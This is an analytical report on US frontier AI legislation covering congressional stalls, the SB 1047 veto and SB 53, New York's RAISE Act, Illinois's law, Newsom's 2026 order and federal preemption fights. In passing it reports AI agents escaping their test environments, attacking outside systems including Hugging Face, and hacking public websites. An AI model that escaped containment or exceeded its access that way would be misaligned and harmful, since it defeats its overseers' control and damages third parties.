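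Rozen reported that the House planned to sit for one week before the 3 November election, while the Senate expected to be in Washington for three. On 16 September, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan group in urging House leaders to act at once, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026). Johnson had already signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before it left for six weeks. He argued that the companies "can self-police".

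A markup would not have been enough. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. They stalled because the majority's leaders did not schedule them. The FRONTIER Act was probably not among the eleven, since it was still in committee on 9 September.

It is less clear that Johnson was holding back a majority. Roll Call judged in mid-September that no AI safety bill had a critical mass of support. The FRONTIER Act's preemption put off some Democrats and some safety advocates, and Roy's objection suggests that the bill would have lost some Republicans too. But Hakeem Jeffries of New York, the House Democratic leader, had cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI. Because Johnson never held a floor vote, neither side can prove its case, and the sponsors do not know which provisions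 they would have to change to win.

Trahan revised the bill on 19 November, after the election. Once the House has sent a bill to committee, a sponsor who wants to change the text has to get the committee to adopt the changes at a markup or introduce a new bill. With only weeks left in the Congress, the revision is mainly useful as a starting point for 2027.

Even if Congress acted quickly in 2027, the bill would take months to bind anyone. As introduced, it would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and the rules for licensing their auditors, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. If Congress passed the same text in March 2027, both would be due in about September, 14 months after the sponsors introduced the bill.

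### Hawley and Blumenthal ask for a vote

Hawley and Blumenthal appealed directly to the people who control the schedule to move their bill forward. The bill, S. 2938, would have the Energy Department set up a programme to test advanced AI and evaluate the risk of serious incidents, including loss of control. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this informally, and he wanted to make sure it continued.

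In mid-September the two senators wrote to congressional leaders to press for a vote, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." Solender (2026), who first obtained the letter, reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that it cited recent incidents in which swarms of AI agents had hacked public websites and systems.

The senators' letter could embarrass the leaders but could not force them to act. Thune would have had to give a rival bill up to nine days of floor time while still negotiating his own, in the same month his deputy warned that time was short. In the House, Johnson had ruled out action before the recess. Neither leader had to formally refuse the senators, and by early December there was no public report of a vote on the bill in either chamber.

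Solender pointed out that crises sometimes do produce major bipartisan laws, citing three from the 2021–22 Congress on infrastructure spending, semiconductors and research, and gun safety. But the Senate majority leader wanted all three to pass. Hawley and Blumenthal had a crisis and a sponsor from each party, but no leader willing to give floor time to their bill.

### What the midterms change

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take control when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. They will then have the power to subpoena witnesses and documents, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the investigations that members plan. The FRONTIER Act, S. 2938, Warner's bill and any of the eleven House bills still waiting will expire by 3 January unless they become law. Sponsors can reintroduce the same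 text the next day, but they lose any committee approval and any discharge petition signatures.

The election also made a deal in the lame-duck session less likely, unless Republicans offer much more than they did in September. Republicans who want to override state laws have a reason to settle while they still hold the committee chairs, but Democrats have a reason to wait until January, when they will choose which bills get a markup.

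The incoming leaders who schedule bills look friendlier to regulation. Jeffries is in line to become Speaker. On 1 December, Senate Democrats chose Chuck Schumer of New York as majority leader, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). His challenger, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, had made AI central to his campaign, complaining that "the Senate moves like a glacier". Lee (2026), in *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer*, counted 12 votes for Van Hollen. Cantwell may return as chair of the Commerce Committee, where she could put her own framework on the agenda.

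Better scheduling will not remove the other obstacles. In a letter of 19 November, Sen. John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026). They would then need four Republican votes to reach the 60 required for cloture, rather than the 13 they would need today. Four Republicans are much easier to find than 13, but they will have their own conditions, likely including preemption. Cruz will lose control of the committee's agenda but can still object on the floor, and President Trump will still have his veto.

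### The proposed select committee

Hickenlooper wrote to Schumer and Van Hollen while they were competing for the leadership. He asked for a "day-one plan" on AI and proposed a select committee, a special panel outside the standing committees, with the power and resources to help the Senate keep pace with the technology. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had already called for a bipartisan select committee on 29 September, the day Cruz objected to Warner's bill (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Ruben Gallego of Arizona had also made a similar request. In the House, Lieu had privately suggested a select committee to Democratic leaders.

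The next day, Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating how best to regulate AI quickly. Van Hollen preferred a joint committee of both chambers, partly because AI touches every standing Senate committee. Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (2026) reported that he also wanted to strengthen the existing committees' oversight. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* also argued for a joint committee to address the danger of AI systems automating AI research. Schumer's spokesperson instead told Giella about months of work with the incoming committee chairs on an agenda for January.

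The strongest argument for a new committee is that responsibility for AI is scattered. Sen. Gallego's office listed national security, workers, children, privacy, civil rights, elections, infrastructure and energy among the subjects his proposed committee should examine, and no standing committee covers all of those. A dedicated committee could also build expertise that members handling many other issues lack.

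But the select committee would speed up legislation only if it could send bills to the floor. Hickenlooper wrote that his committee would "complement" the existing ones, which suggests that the standing committees would keep that power. In that case, Cantwell's committee would still decide whether a frontier AI bill got a markup, while the new panel could hold hearings, publish findings and apply pressure. If the select committee could approve bills itself, the standing chairs would have to give up or share some of their jurisdiction, which they would have strong reason to resist.

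The House had a similar argument over climate change in 2007, when Speaker Nancy Pelosi created a select committee on global warming. John Dingell, who chaired Energy and Commerce, fought the idea, and the new committee could investigate but not write legislation. Two years later, the House's big climate bill went through Dingell's old committee and passed the House by 219 to 212, but the Senate never voted on it.

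Setting up a new AI committee would also take time. The Senate would need to pass a resolution, which opponents could filibuster, and a joint committee would also need the House's agreement. Leaders would then have to appoint members, and the committee would have to hire staff. Cantwell's committee already has members and staff, so a markup there is the faster route if Democrats want a bill on the floor in the spring of 2027.

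## The governor's veto and the threat of it

State legislatures have passed frontier AI bills, but Congress has not. Since 2024, four of these bills have reached governors who could veto them on their own. Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The fourth bill, from Illinois, became law without a veto.

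### What an override takes

Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of the full membership of each house, or 54 of 80 votes in the Assembly and 27 of 40 in the Senate. An absence therefore has the same effect as a no vote, and NBC Bay Area noted that even a vote of 53 to 0 in the Assembly would fail. Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files* points out that neither house has to hold an override vote.

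The Los Angeles Times' *California Politics* (2021) reported 8,710 vetoes over four decades and no overrides. The last successful override was in 1979 or early 1980 (accounts differ). Legislators have attempted overrides since then, although CalMatters (2024) reported no attempts since 1979. The state Senate voted to override a veto in 1984, and again in the 1990s with exactly the 27 votes it needed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wilson’s Veto of Deportation Bill Stands as Override Fails*. Both attempts failed in the Assembly. Republicans tried again in January 2012 and failed. The Los Angeles Times' *Republicans fail in rare attempt to override governor’s veto* (2012) reported that the Senate's Democratic leader said an override was only for issues of "great importance" on which he and his Republican counterpart agreed.

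California legislators usually have enough votes to override a veto but are reluctant to do so. Newsom vetoed 189 bills in 2024, and CalMatters found that about 90% of them had passed with more than two-thirds support. Supporters could have overridden roughly 170 of those vetoes by voting the same way again. Dan Schnur, a politics professor, attributed legislators' reluctance to party loyalty and self-protection. Democrats control both houses and the governorship. Voting to override is much riskier for them than voting for the original bill, because it would embarrass the leader of their own party, who can also veto their other bills.

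### How a threat changes a bill

A governor whose vetoes always stand can often get her way without using one. Suppose AI bills run from 0 (no law) to 10 (the strictest law anyone proposes), and the governor likes a bill less the further it is from 3. Having no law is three points from her ideal, so she would rather sign any bill below 6 than have no law. Legislators who want an 8 and know her limit will send her a bill just under 6, and she will sign it.

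In practice legislators have to guess the governor's limit. If they guess too high and send her an 8, she vetoes it and the law stays at 0 until they try again. She also has a reason to exaggerate. If she warns that she will veto anything above 4, and legislators believe her, she gets a 4 when she would have accepted nearly 6. They can find out whether she is bluffing only by sending her a stricter bill and risking a veto.

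A governor's veto threat is weaker if two-thirds of each house would override the veto, or if voters would punish the governor for it. The threat also works only if legislators hear about it in time to change the bill. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act differed greatly in this respect.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and some expensive modifications of those models. It aimed to prevent "critical harm". The main kinds were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or a model acting with little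 human oversight.

A developer of a covered model would have had to:

- write a safety and security protocol before training began, follow it, and publish a version with trade secrets and other sensitive details removed;
- be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of training, of the model and of every modified copy under its control;
- test whether the model could cause critical harm, and neither release it nor put it to use if the risk was unreasonable;
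- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026;
- send the state attorney general a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior executive;
- report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

The shutdown duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves. The bill also protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity and purpose of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

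The attorney general could have sued over any violation and asked a court to order the developer to comply. Large fines would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the limits would have been $20 million and $60 million.

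A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations, which from 2027 would have updated the compute threshold each year without a new statute.

### The votes and the two camps

The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on 21 May 2024, according to Plural Policy's *SB 1047*. The Assembly passed an amended version 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the changes 30 to 9 the next day. The bill had also cleared the suspense file in both houses, a stage where many costly bills fail.

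Legislators amended the bill ten times, often to meet objections. The versions in CalMatters' *SB 1047* show that they removed a proposed state division for frontier models and replaced a certification under penalty of perjury with the signed statement. But not every change weakened the bill, since they also moved the first audits up from 2028 to 2026.

SB 1047 passed the Senate with three more votes than an override needed. It fell six short of that threshold in the Assembly, where FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists 15 members as not voting. This put it among the minority of bills vetoed that year that lacked two-thirds support in both houses. To override the veto, supporters would have had to win over six of those 15 members and persuade those who had voted for the bill to defy the governor.

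The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, listed its supporters in a joint release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The supporters included more than 70 academics, among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies; and several large unions. Elon Musk, founder of the AI developer xAI, praised the bill, and Anthropic considered it good on balance.

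Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had warned the bill could drive businesses out of California, and that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, had urged Newsom not to sign it. The state's chamber of commerce thought it would have "stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber, 2024). Several of the largest developers, though not all, fiercely opposed the bill, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026).

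The warning that businesses would leave California was one of the weaker arguments against the bill. The bill would have applied to any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based, so a developer that moved its headquarters to Texas would still have had to comply or give up its Californian customers.

### Newsom's reasons and the replies

Newsom received the bill on 9 September 2024 and vetoed it on 29 September. The Legislature had finished its two-year session at the end of August, so it could not amend the text to meet his objections. Supporters could attempt an override or start again with a new bill.

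In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) first objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The bill's flexibility only partly answers this. State officials could have changed the threshold for the number of operations, but not the $100 million minimum, so a cheap model would have been exempt however dangerous it was. Newsom's objection is a reason to add small models to the bill, but it doesn't explain why the largest ones should have no binding rules in the meantime.

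His next complaint was that the bill ignored how a system was used. It made no distinction for high-risk settings, critical decisions or sensitive data, and in his view it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. Regulating by use makes sense for software that screens loan applications, but it works less well for a general-purpose model, because the developer cannot know in advance who will ask it for help with a weapon. The testing duties also applied to the model as a whole, so a developer wouldn't have had to repeat them for each basic function. Wiener told KQED that the harms in the bill were ones "people are trying to perpetrate today", such as shutting down the electric grid.

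Newsom also feared that the bill would curtail innovation. Wiener had called the bill "light-touch" and in line with the voluntary commitments that companies including OpenAI had already made. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* made the same point about testing for dangerous capabilities, which OpenAI, Google and Meta had promised to do. If the companies meant to keep those promises, the extra cost of testing would have been small. But they hadn't promised to accept yearly outside audits or fines tied to the cost of training, and these requirements could have changed how they weighed a risky release.

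Newsom's last objection was about evidence. He wrote that any California-only approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and he pointed to guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing. In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", because leading AI researchers had helped to write it. Their involvement shows that the drafters were well informed, but not that the risks were near. However, the bill required developers to consider the institute's guidance as it came out, so passing it would not have meant ignoring federal research.

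Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that California could act without Congress. Wiener found the veto message contradictory because it criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

A year later, Newsom signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations and no general test of how a model is used. His first two objections may have mattered less than he said. A more charitable explanation is that a crude threshold does less harm when developers who cross it must publish documents than when they face a ban on release.

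Wiener also complained about timing, writing that he would have welcomed the governor's input "during the legislative process when there was time to make changes to the bill". If that is accurate, legislators had to guess what Newsom would sign, and the ten rounds of amendments addressed other people's objections. An earlier warning might have produced a weaker law in 2024 instead of none.

### What replaced it in California

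On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that experts would help the state develop guardrails for powerful models. They included the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, as KQED reported. The group released its report in June 2025, while Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was before the Legislature. This time legislators could see the advisers' recommendations before settling the text. They finished work on it on 13 September, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

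SB 53 kept the published safety plan, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Compared with SB 1047, it dropped:

- the duty to be able to shut a model down;
- the yearly outside audit;
- the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and the duty of reasonable care behind it;
- the customer checks by operators of computing clusters;
- the Board of Frontier Models and the power to update the compute threshold by regulation;
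- fines linked to the cost of training, which gave way to a fixed maximum of $1 million per violation.

It also extended the normal deadline for incident reports from 72 hours to 15 days. Lost Coast Outpost described the result as a compromise that required transparency instead of regulatory control.

Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the law had been weakened after lobbying by the technology industry. The lobbying and the threat of another veto are hard to separate as causes. Companies had also opposed the stricter 2024 bill, but the Legislature passed it. The veto of that bill gave their objections more weight in 2025, because a sponsor who ignored them had good reason to expect another veto.

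The narrower law can also be defended on its merits. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, since it holds developers to their own commitments. This argument supports the law's approach to safety plans better than its lack of audits, because an auditor can check whether a company has kept its commitments without a regulator having to predict the technology. SB 1047's auditors would have done much the same, since the duties they were to check included following the developer's own protocol.

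### New York and the threat of a veto

The New York Legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored it. The vote was 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly, well above the 42 and 100 votes needed to override a veto.

Hochul did not act for six months. New York's legislators can hold a bill after passing it, and they usually send it to the governor when her office is ready for it. The second half of the year therefore becomes a negotiation, in which the governor can ask for changes and the sponsors know they risk a veto if they refuse.

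Technology companies and their trade groups lobbied Hochul to scale the bill back. She proposed replacing much of it with language from SB 53, which was already law in California and which the industry could cite as a milder model. Meanwhile, a political committee funded by technology investors had made Bores, who was running for Congress, its first target. The sponsors accepted most of Hochul's changes but resisted others.

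New York's governor signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it in the new session, an arrangement known in the state as a chapter amendment. The Legislature's promise is not legally binding, but breaking it would make the governor's signature much harder to get next time. Legislators passed the changes in early 2026.

| | As passed in June 2025 | After the amendments |
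|---|---|---|
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Who has the main duties | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power for training | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
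| State oversight | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start date | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 |

Hochul never vetoed the bill, but it lost its release ban, as California's had, and its maximum fines fell by 90%. The sponsors kept a much shorter reporting deadline than California's and gained an office that was not in the original bill. Their large majorities may have helped. Legislators could in theory have overridden Hochul, and vetoing a bill that only one senator had opposed would have been awkward for her a year before she faced re-election.

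It is harder to say whether she would have carried out the threat. If she would have signed the June text rather than have no law, the sponsors gave up the ban unnecessarily, but they could not find out without risking the whole act. The new terms were also close to a law that another Democratic governor had just signed, so she could easily have defended refusing to go further.

### Illinois, where no veto came

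The Illinois act of 6 July 2026 largely follows the California model, but it adds a yearly outside audit, which Newsom vetoed in 2024 and California left out of SB 53. The act predates the Hugging Face break-in by a few days, so the break-in cannot be why Illinois went further.

The Illinois constitution makes a veto easier to override, requiring three-fifths of each house, or 71 of 118 representatives and 36 of 59 senators. The governor can also return a bill with specific changes, which a simple majority of each house can accept. This "amendatory veto" lets a governor openly seek the kind of changes that Hochul negotiated in private. Governor JB Pritzker used neither power on the AI bill.

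The threat of a veto may have affected the Illinois law even though the governor signed it. Sponsors often ask a governor's staff what he will accept, and any concessions they make at that stage don't appear in the record of vetoes. The law does show that a governor can approve an audit requirement. Two other states had already passed laws covering the same companies by then, which probably made it harder to argue that a third law would drive them away.

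### Newsom's order of September 2026

By September 2026 Newsom was asking for much of what he had vetoed. On 9 September he signed two laws on independent checks of AI models. SB 813 sets up a system for approving "independent verification organisations", and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to hire a verification organisation or an auditor.

Nine days later came the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, including at least:

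- independent verifiers stationed inside the laboratories of large frontier developers;
- independent checks of the safety frameworks and risk assessments that those companies file;
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works;
- a wider definition of reportable incidents, to cover a range of cases in which developers lose control of a model.

Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, linked the governor's change of position to public alarm after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and attacked outside systems. Newsom had asked for evidence in 2024, and these incidents provided some. On that reading, he was consistent and changed his position because the facts had changed. But a law meant to prevent such incidents is most useful before they happen, as he also acknowledged in 2024.

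SB 1047 might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. The shutdown capability it required would have helped only after somebody noticed the problem, and OpenAI noticed too late. An outside auditor might have found the weak monitoring earlier, though nobody can know that. The bill's definition of an incident would probably have fitted the case better than SB 53's, because it included a model acting on its own or a critical failure of technical controls, if either demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

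An executive order directs state agencies and cannot impose these duties on companies, so the agency's recommendations, which Newsom published on 18 November, still need the Legislature to act. Some go further than SB 1047. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards and could order a shutdown in an emergency or limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI without human input. SB 1047 would have required developers to be capable of a shutdown, but let them describe when they would use it. Incident reports would be due within 48 hours, a day sooner than under the vetoed bill, as Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reported.

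Legislators can introduce proposals when they return on 7 December, and Newsom leaves office in early January. Unless the Legislature acts within those weeks, his successor, Xavier Becerra, will sign or veto the resulting bill. Becerra has promised to work with legislators to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". The 2024 veto still stands, but Becerra's promise includes something like one of the provisions it blocked.

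### How long the rules were delayed

Comparing the date each rule would have started with the date it did start gives an estimate of the delay. SB 1047 would have taken effect on 1 January 2025, the usual date for a California bill signed the previous autumn. For rules that California still lacks, the last column is based on the assumption that legislators pass an ordinary bill in 2027 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2028.

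| Rule | Start under the original bill | Actual start | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: safety plans and incident reports | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| California: ability to shut a model down | January 2025 | None yet | 23 so far, 36 if it starts in 2028 |
| California: yearly outside audits | January 2026 | None yet | 11 so far, 24 if they start in 2028 |
| New York: RAISE Act | March 2026 | January 2027 | 9 to 10 |

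The New York figure assumes that Hochul would have signed the original bill in December 2025 in any case. If she had signed it as soon as it passed, it would have taken effect around September 2025, and the delay would be about 15 months. The California figures could shrink if legislators pass an urgency bill, which takes effect at once but needs two-thirds of each house. They could also overstate the delay caused by the veto, because a developer's lawsuit might have delayed SB 1047 anyway.

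A veto in California usually delays a bill by about a year, because most bills reach the governor in September and the sponsor normally has to wait until the next autumn for another decision. The day before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom vetoed another of Wiener's bills, on the companies that manage prescription drug benefits. He signed a new version a little over 12 months later, on 11 October 2025. In that case, too, his administration objected to part of the new bill while Wiener could still change it.

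Supporters of a vetoed rule can also propose it to voters as a ballot initiative, which a governor cannot veto. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill to protect children who use AI chatbots. The next month the founder of Common Sense Media, the group behind the bill, filed an initiative to restore those protections. OpenAI responded with a competing initiative, which suggests that the company took the threat seriously. The following September Newsom signed 13 bills on protecting children from technology.

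These bills had determined sponsors and a lot of public attention, so they make vetoes look less final than they are. Wiener introduced another bill, but many sponsors of the other 188 bills vetoed in 2024 may not have. Even in these cases, one rule has not been revived. Both SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have made it illegal to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Neither state has such a ban today, and the main proposals that Newsom announced in November don't include one.

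## Preemption: stopping state rules from Washington

Even if a governor does not veto a state AI law, federal law can override it. This is called preemption, and it rests on the clause of the US Constitution that makes federal law supreme. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute. Courts also infer preemption where a company cannot obey both laws, where the state law would obstruct the federal one, or where Congress has regulated a field so fully that it left the states no room. Preemption always requires a valid federal statute, or a rule that an agency made under one.

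Republicans in Congress and President Trump have tried to hold back state AI laws since May 2025. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a statute that did so.

### Five tools and what they do to a state law

News reports often call all of these attempts "preemption" or "a ban", but they work differently.

| Tool | What it does | Effect on a state law already in force |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Bars states from making or enforcing AI rules for a set number of years, with or without federal rules in their place | The law stays on the books, but the state cannot enforce it until the ban ends |
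| Federal ceiling | Sets a federal rule and displaces state rules on the same subject, including stricter ones | The state cannot enforce the parts that overlap |
| Federal floor | Sets a federal minimum and lets states go further | A stricter law stands |
| Condition on federal funds | Withholds money from states that regulate | The law stands if the state gives up the money |
| Executive order | Tells federal agencies to sue, attach conditions to grants or start writing rules | The law stands unless a court blocks it or an agency validly overrides it |

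A moratorium with no federal rules behind it may be legally weaker than a ceiling. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from authorising sports betting. It held that Congress can regulate people and companies but cannot tell state legislatures which laws to pass. Defenders of a moratorium could answer that it gives companies a right to operate free of state rules, which the Court allows. No court has tested this argument for AI.

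Conditions on federal funds have limits too. Congress must state the conditions clearly, and it cannot make refusing them so costly that a state has no real choice. A president who adds conditions that Congress never wrote has an even weaker legal position.

### The moratorium in the House

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into their budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. With some exceptions, it would have barred states from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, and it set no federal safety duties in their place. None of the three state frontier laws existed yet, so the ban would have made all of them unenforceable from the start.

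The first four counts below come from official records: a committee roll call from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of May 21, 2025* (2025) and the Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025). The last comes from Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*.

| Date in 2025 | What the vote decided | Count |
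|---|---|---|
| 18 May | House Budget Committee sends the package to the House | 17 to 16, 4 present |
| 22 May | House passes the package, including the moratorium | 215 to 214, 1 present |
| 1 July | Senate removes the moratorium | 99 to 1 |
| 1 July | Senate passes the package without it | 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie |
| 3 July | House accepts the Senate's version | 218 to 214 |

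The House never held a separate floor vote on the moratorium. The resolution that set the terms of debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Providing for Consideration of H.R. 1, One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025), waived all points of order against considering the bill, and members then voted on the whole package of tax cuts and spending changes. The four Republicans who voted "present" in committee were holding out over Medicaid and clean energy subsidies, and AI had little to do with their votes.

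Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, was one of the 215 members who voted for the bill. In June she said she had not known that it contained the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. A no from her would have defeated the bill 215 to 214, but party leaders would probably have found another way to pass it. The Western Journal's *House Passes 'Big Beautiful Bill' by Narrowest of Margins* lists two Republicans, Andrew Garbarino and David Schweikert, who did not vote, and both backed the final version in July. The leaders could also have dropped the moratorium. The one-vote margin measured support for the whole package, and at least one member who voted for it opposed the AI provision.

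### Why the Senate version turned on broadband money

The package went through the Senate under reconciliation, a procedure for budget bills that limits debate and so lets them pass with a simple majority instead of 60 votes. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can challenge a provision that has no more than an incidental effect on spending or revenue, and keeping it then takes 60 votes. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on procedure, says which provisions comply with the rule.

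A plain ban on state AI laws has no obvious effect on the federal budget, so Senator Cruz rewrote it as a condition on federal funding. According to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*, the first Senate version would have barred states that regulated AI from a $42 billion broadband programme. Cruz then narrowed the penalty to losing access to a new $500 million AI fund. The parliamentarian accepted this approach on 21 June, according to CFO Dive, or 22 June, according to Mintz (2025).

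The change got the provision past the rule but greatly weakened it. Split equally among 50 states, $500 million is $10 million each, which California could easily have turned down to keep its laws, while $42 billion is about $840 million each. Senator Cantwell's office argued that the new text still indirectly put the larger sum at stake, and Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reported that outside groups quickly spread the same warning. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the parliamentarian was reviewing the issue by 27 June. Cruz had needed the link to broadband money to satisfy the budget rules, but it gave senators from rural states a reason to oppose him.

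### The deal that lasted a day

Republican senators Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin already firmly opposed the ban. Over the last weekend of June, Cruz negotiated with Blackburn. Their version cut the ban to five years and, according to StateScoop, exempted laws that protect children online and laws that protect people's names, images and likenesses. The second exemption particularly interested Blackburn because her state, Tennessee, has a law against copying musicians' voices with AI.

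Critics said the exceptions were too weak to save the laws listed in them. Cantwell said the amendment "does nothing to protect kids or consumers", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. On 30 June, Blackburn backed out of the deal. News From The States reported that she called its language "unacceptable" because it gave states less room to protect children than a separate bill, the Kids Online Safety Act.

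She then offered an amendment with Cantwell to strike the section. Klobuchar, Kim and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, joined as cosponsors that day (Congressional Record, 2025). The Senate adopted the amendment at 4:24 the next morning. Cruz voted to remove his own provision, as Andrews noted in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only no vote and later voted against the whole package.

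### What 99 to 1 hides

The amendment needed 51 votes. All 47 Democrats and their allies were likely to support it, and six Republicans had come out against the moratorium or were expected to vote against it: Blackburn, Hawley, Johnson, Murkowski, Paul and Jerry Moran of Kansas. Even if the other 47 Republicans had all voted to keep the moratorium, they would have lost 53 to 47, and their votes would only have given opponents material for campaign advertisements. Cruz himself said that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote" on it.

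The vote is poor evidence that 99 senators opposed overriding state law. Nobody knows how many of them favored it, and Republican leaders were trying again within five months.

It is also hard to credit Blackburn alone with the result. If she had kept to the deal, the opponents would still have had 52 likely votes, and Cruz would have had to win over two of them to reach a tie, which defeats an amendment. Her support might have persuaded those two, and Cruz lost his most obvious way of getting them when she left the deal.

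The package's narrow margin also mattered. It passed only because the vice president broke a tie, so the leaders could not lose another Republican. Five of the six opponents of the moratorium voted for the package, but any one of them could have threatened not to. Removing the moratorium, which had little to do with taxes, was an easy way to avoid that risk.

### The defence bill and the order of December 2025

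In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, and Trump publicly urged Congress to pass a single federal standard. But the defence bill needs votes from both parties, and its negotiators would customarily consult committee leaders including Cantwell, who had just helped defeat the moratorium. Members of both parties objected, and in early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said leaders would look for another place for the provision. The final bill did not include it.

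Trump signed an executive order instead on 11 December. The text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), said that it was national policy to have a "minimally burdensome" framework for AI. It gave agencies these tasks:

- The attorney general would set up a task force within 30 days, with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
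- The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
- Commerce would also make states with listed laws ineligible for broadband money not used to build networks, as far as federal law allowed. Other agencies would consider similar conditions on their own grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that overrode conflicting state laws.
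- The Federal Trade Commission would explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrode state laws that made models alter truthful outputs.
- White House advisers would draft a bill for Congress.

The advisers' bill could not override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centre infrastructure or a state's own purchase and use of AI. Frontier safety was not among these exceptions. The exceptions applied only to the proposed bill and did not bind the task force, although the White House said it would not target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud.

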